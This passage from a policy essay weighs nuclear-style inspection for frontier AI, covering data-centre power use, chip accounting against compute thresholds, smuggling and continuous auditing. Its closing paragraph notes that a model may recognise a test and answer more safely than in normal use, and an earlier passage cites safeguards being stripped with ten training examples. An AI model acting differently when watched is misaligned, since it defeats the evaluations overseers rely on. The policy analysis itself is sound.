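Belfield argues for borrowing from the nuclear system partly because of the size of the sites. A training run in 2030 might use tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. A building that uses that much power would be hard to hide. It would use 120 million kilowatt-hours a day, about 33,000 times as much as BLOOM, an older language model, which needed about 3,600 a day during training, according to Ansari.

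There are also few companies and governments to inspect. Belfield expects international rules to focus on 5 to 10 companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while export-controlled nuclear goods each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. According to figures cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China has about 15 per cent, so an agreement between them could cover about nine-tenths of it.

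AI secrets are valuable, and the two governments that matter most distrust each other. Both could gain from checking the other, but neither would want to hand over its best model. Hosts of centrifuge plants faced a similar choice and settled on letting inspectors see the pipes but not the rotors. With so few parties, each country would be both host and inspector, so a government that demanded intrusive access would have to expect the same demand in return.

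### Copies, updates and missing computing time

The most serious objection is that anyone can copy a model's weights while leaving the original intact, and that removing the copy's safeguards can be cheap. In one experiment that Gomes cites, researchers weakened a model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than $0.20. Gomes concludes that control should move to the hardware that runs models, and wants an international body with some of the IAEA's functions.

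Counting chips instead of weights only partly answers this objection. A thief still needs many chips to serve a large model to millions of people or to train a better one, but a small model can run on an ordinary computer. Inspectors therefore have a better chance of enforcing a limit on large training runs than a ban on possessing particular weights.

Another objection is that AI has no physical quantity like uranium to account for. The closest substitute is computing work. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second (an assumed but realistic rate), a developer needs

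10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 7 million chip-hours

to reach the threshold. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month, so inspectors would be looking for a gap of about 10 per cent in its accounts. With a million chips, the gap would be only 1 per cent. Large nuclear plants have the same problem.

Missing chips would also make the accounts inaccurate. Gomes notes that by December 2025 American prosecutors had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, a rate that would reach the threshold in under two months. Hashim and colleagues report that members of Congress were investigating the diversion of chips to China through a firm called Megaspeed. In December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned whether Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had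 "counted every one" of the chips his company had sent to Megaspeed, a claim that a registry would have made easier to check.

A threshold for computing work also goes out of date, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with fewer calculations. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts regularly lower the threshold, using tests of what models can do. This would keep the rule relevant, but inspectors would have to find a smaller gap after each reduction. Belfield acknowledges that major improvements in algorithms, or in training spread across many sites, would weaken the case for a system based on large data centres.

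Software can also change overnight, so an inspection's findings may quickly become outdated. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for continuous assurance instead of a single audit, and the SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators would be well placed to test each new version. This would be harder for an international inspectorate, which would need either permanent staff at every large developer or a rule that no new version goes into use until its fingerprint matches that of a tested version.

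An AI model may recognise a test and give safer answers than it would in normal use, a problem that uranium inspections do not have. Inspectors can make tests look more like ordinary work or examine the signals inside the model, but neither method guarantees that they will see its normal behaviour. Counting chips avoids the problem because the count does not depend on the model's answers, but it does not show whether the model is dangerous.
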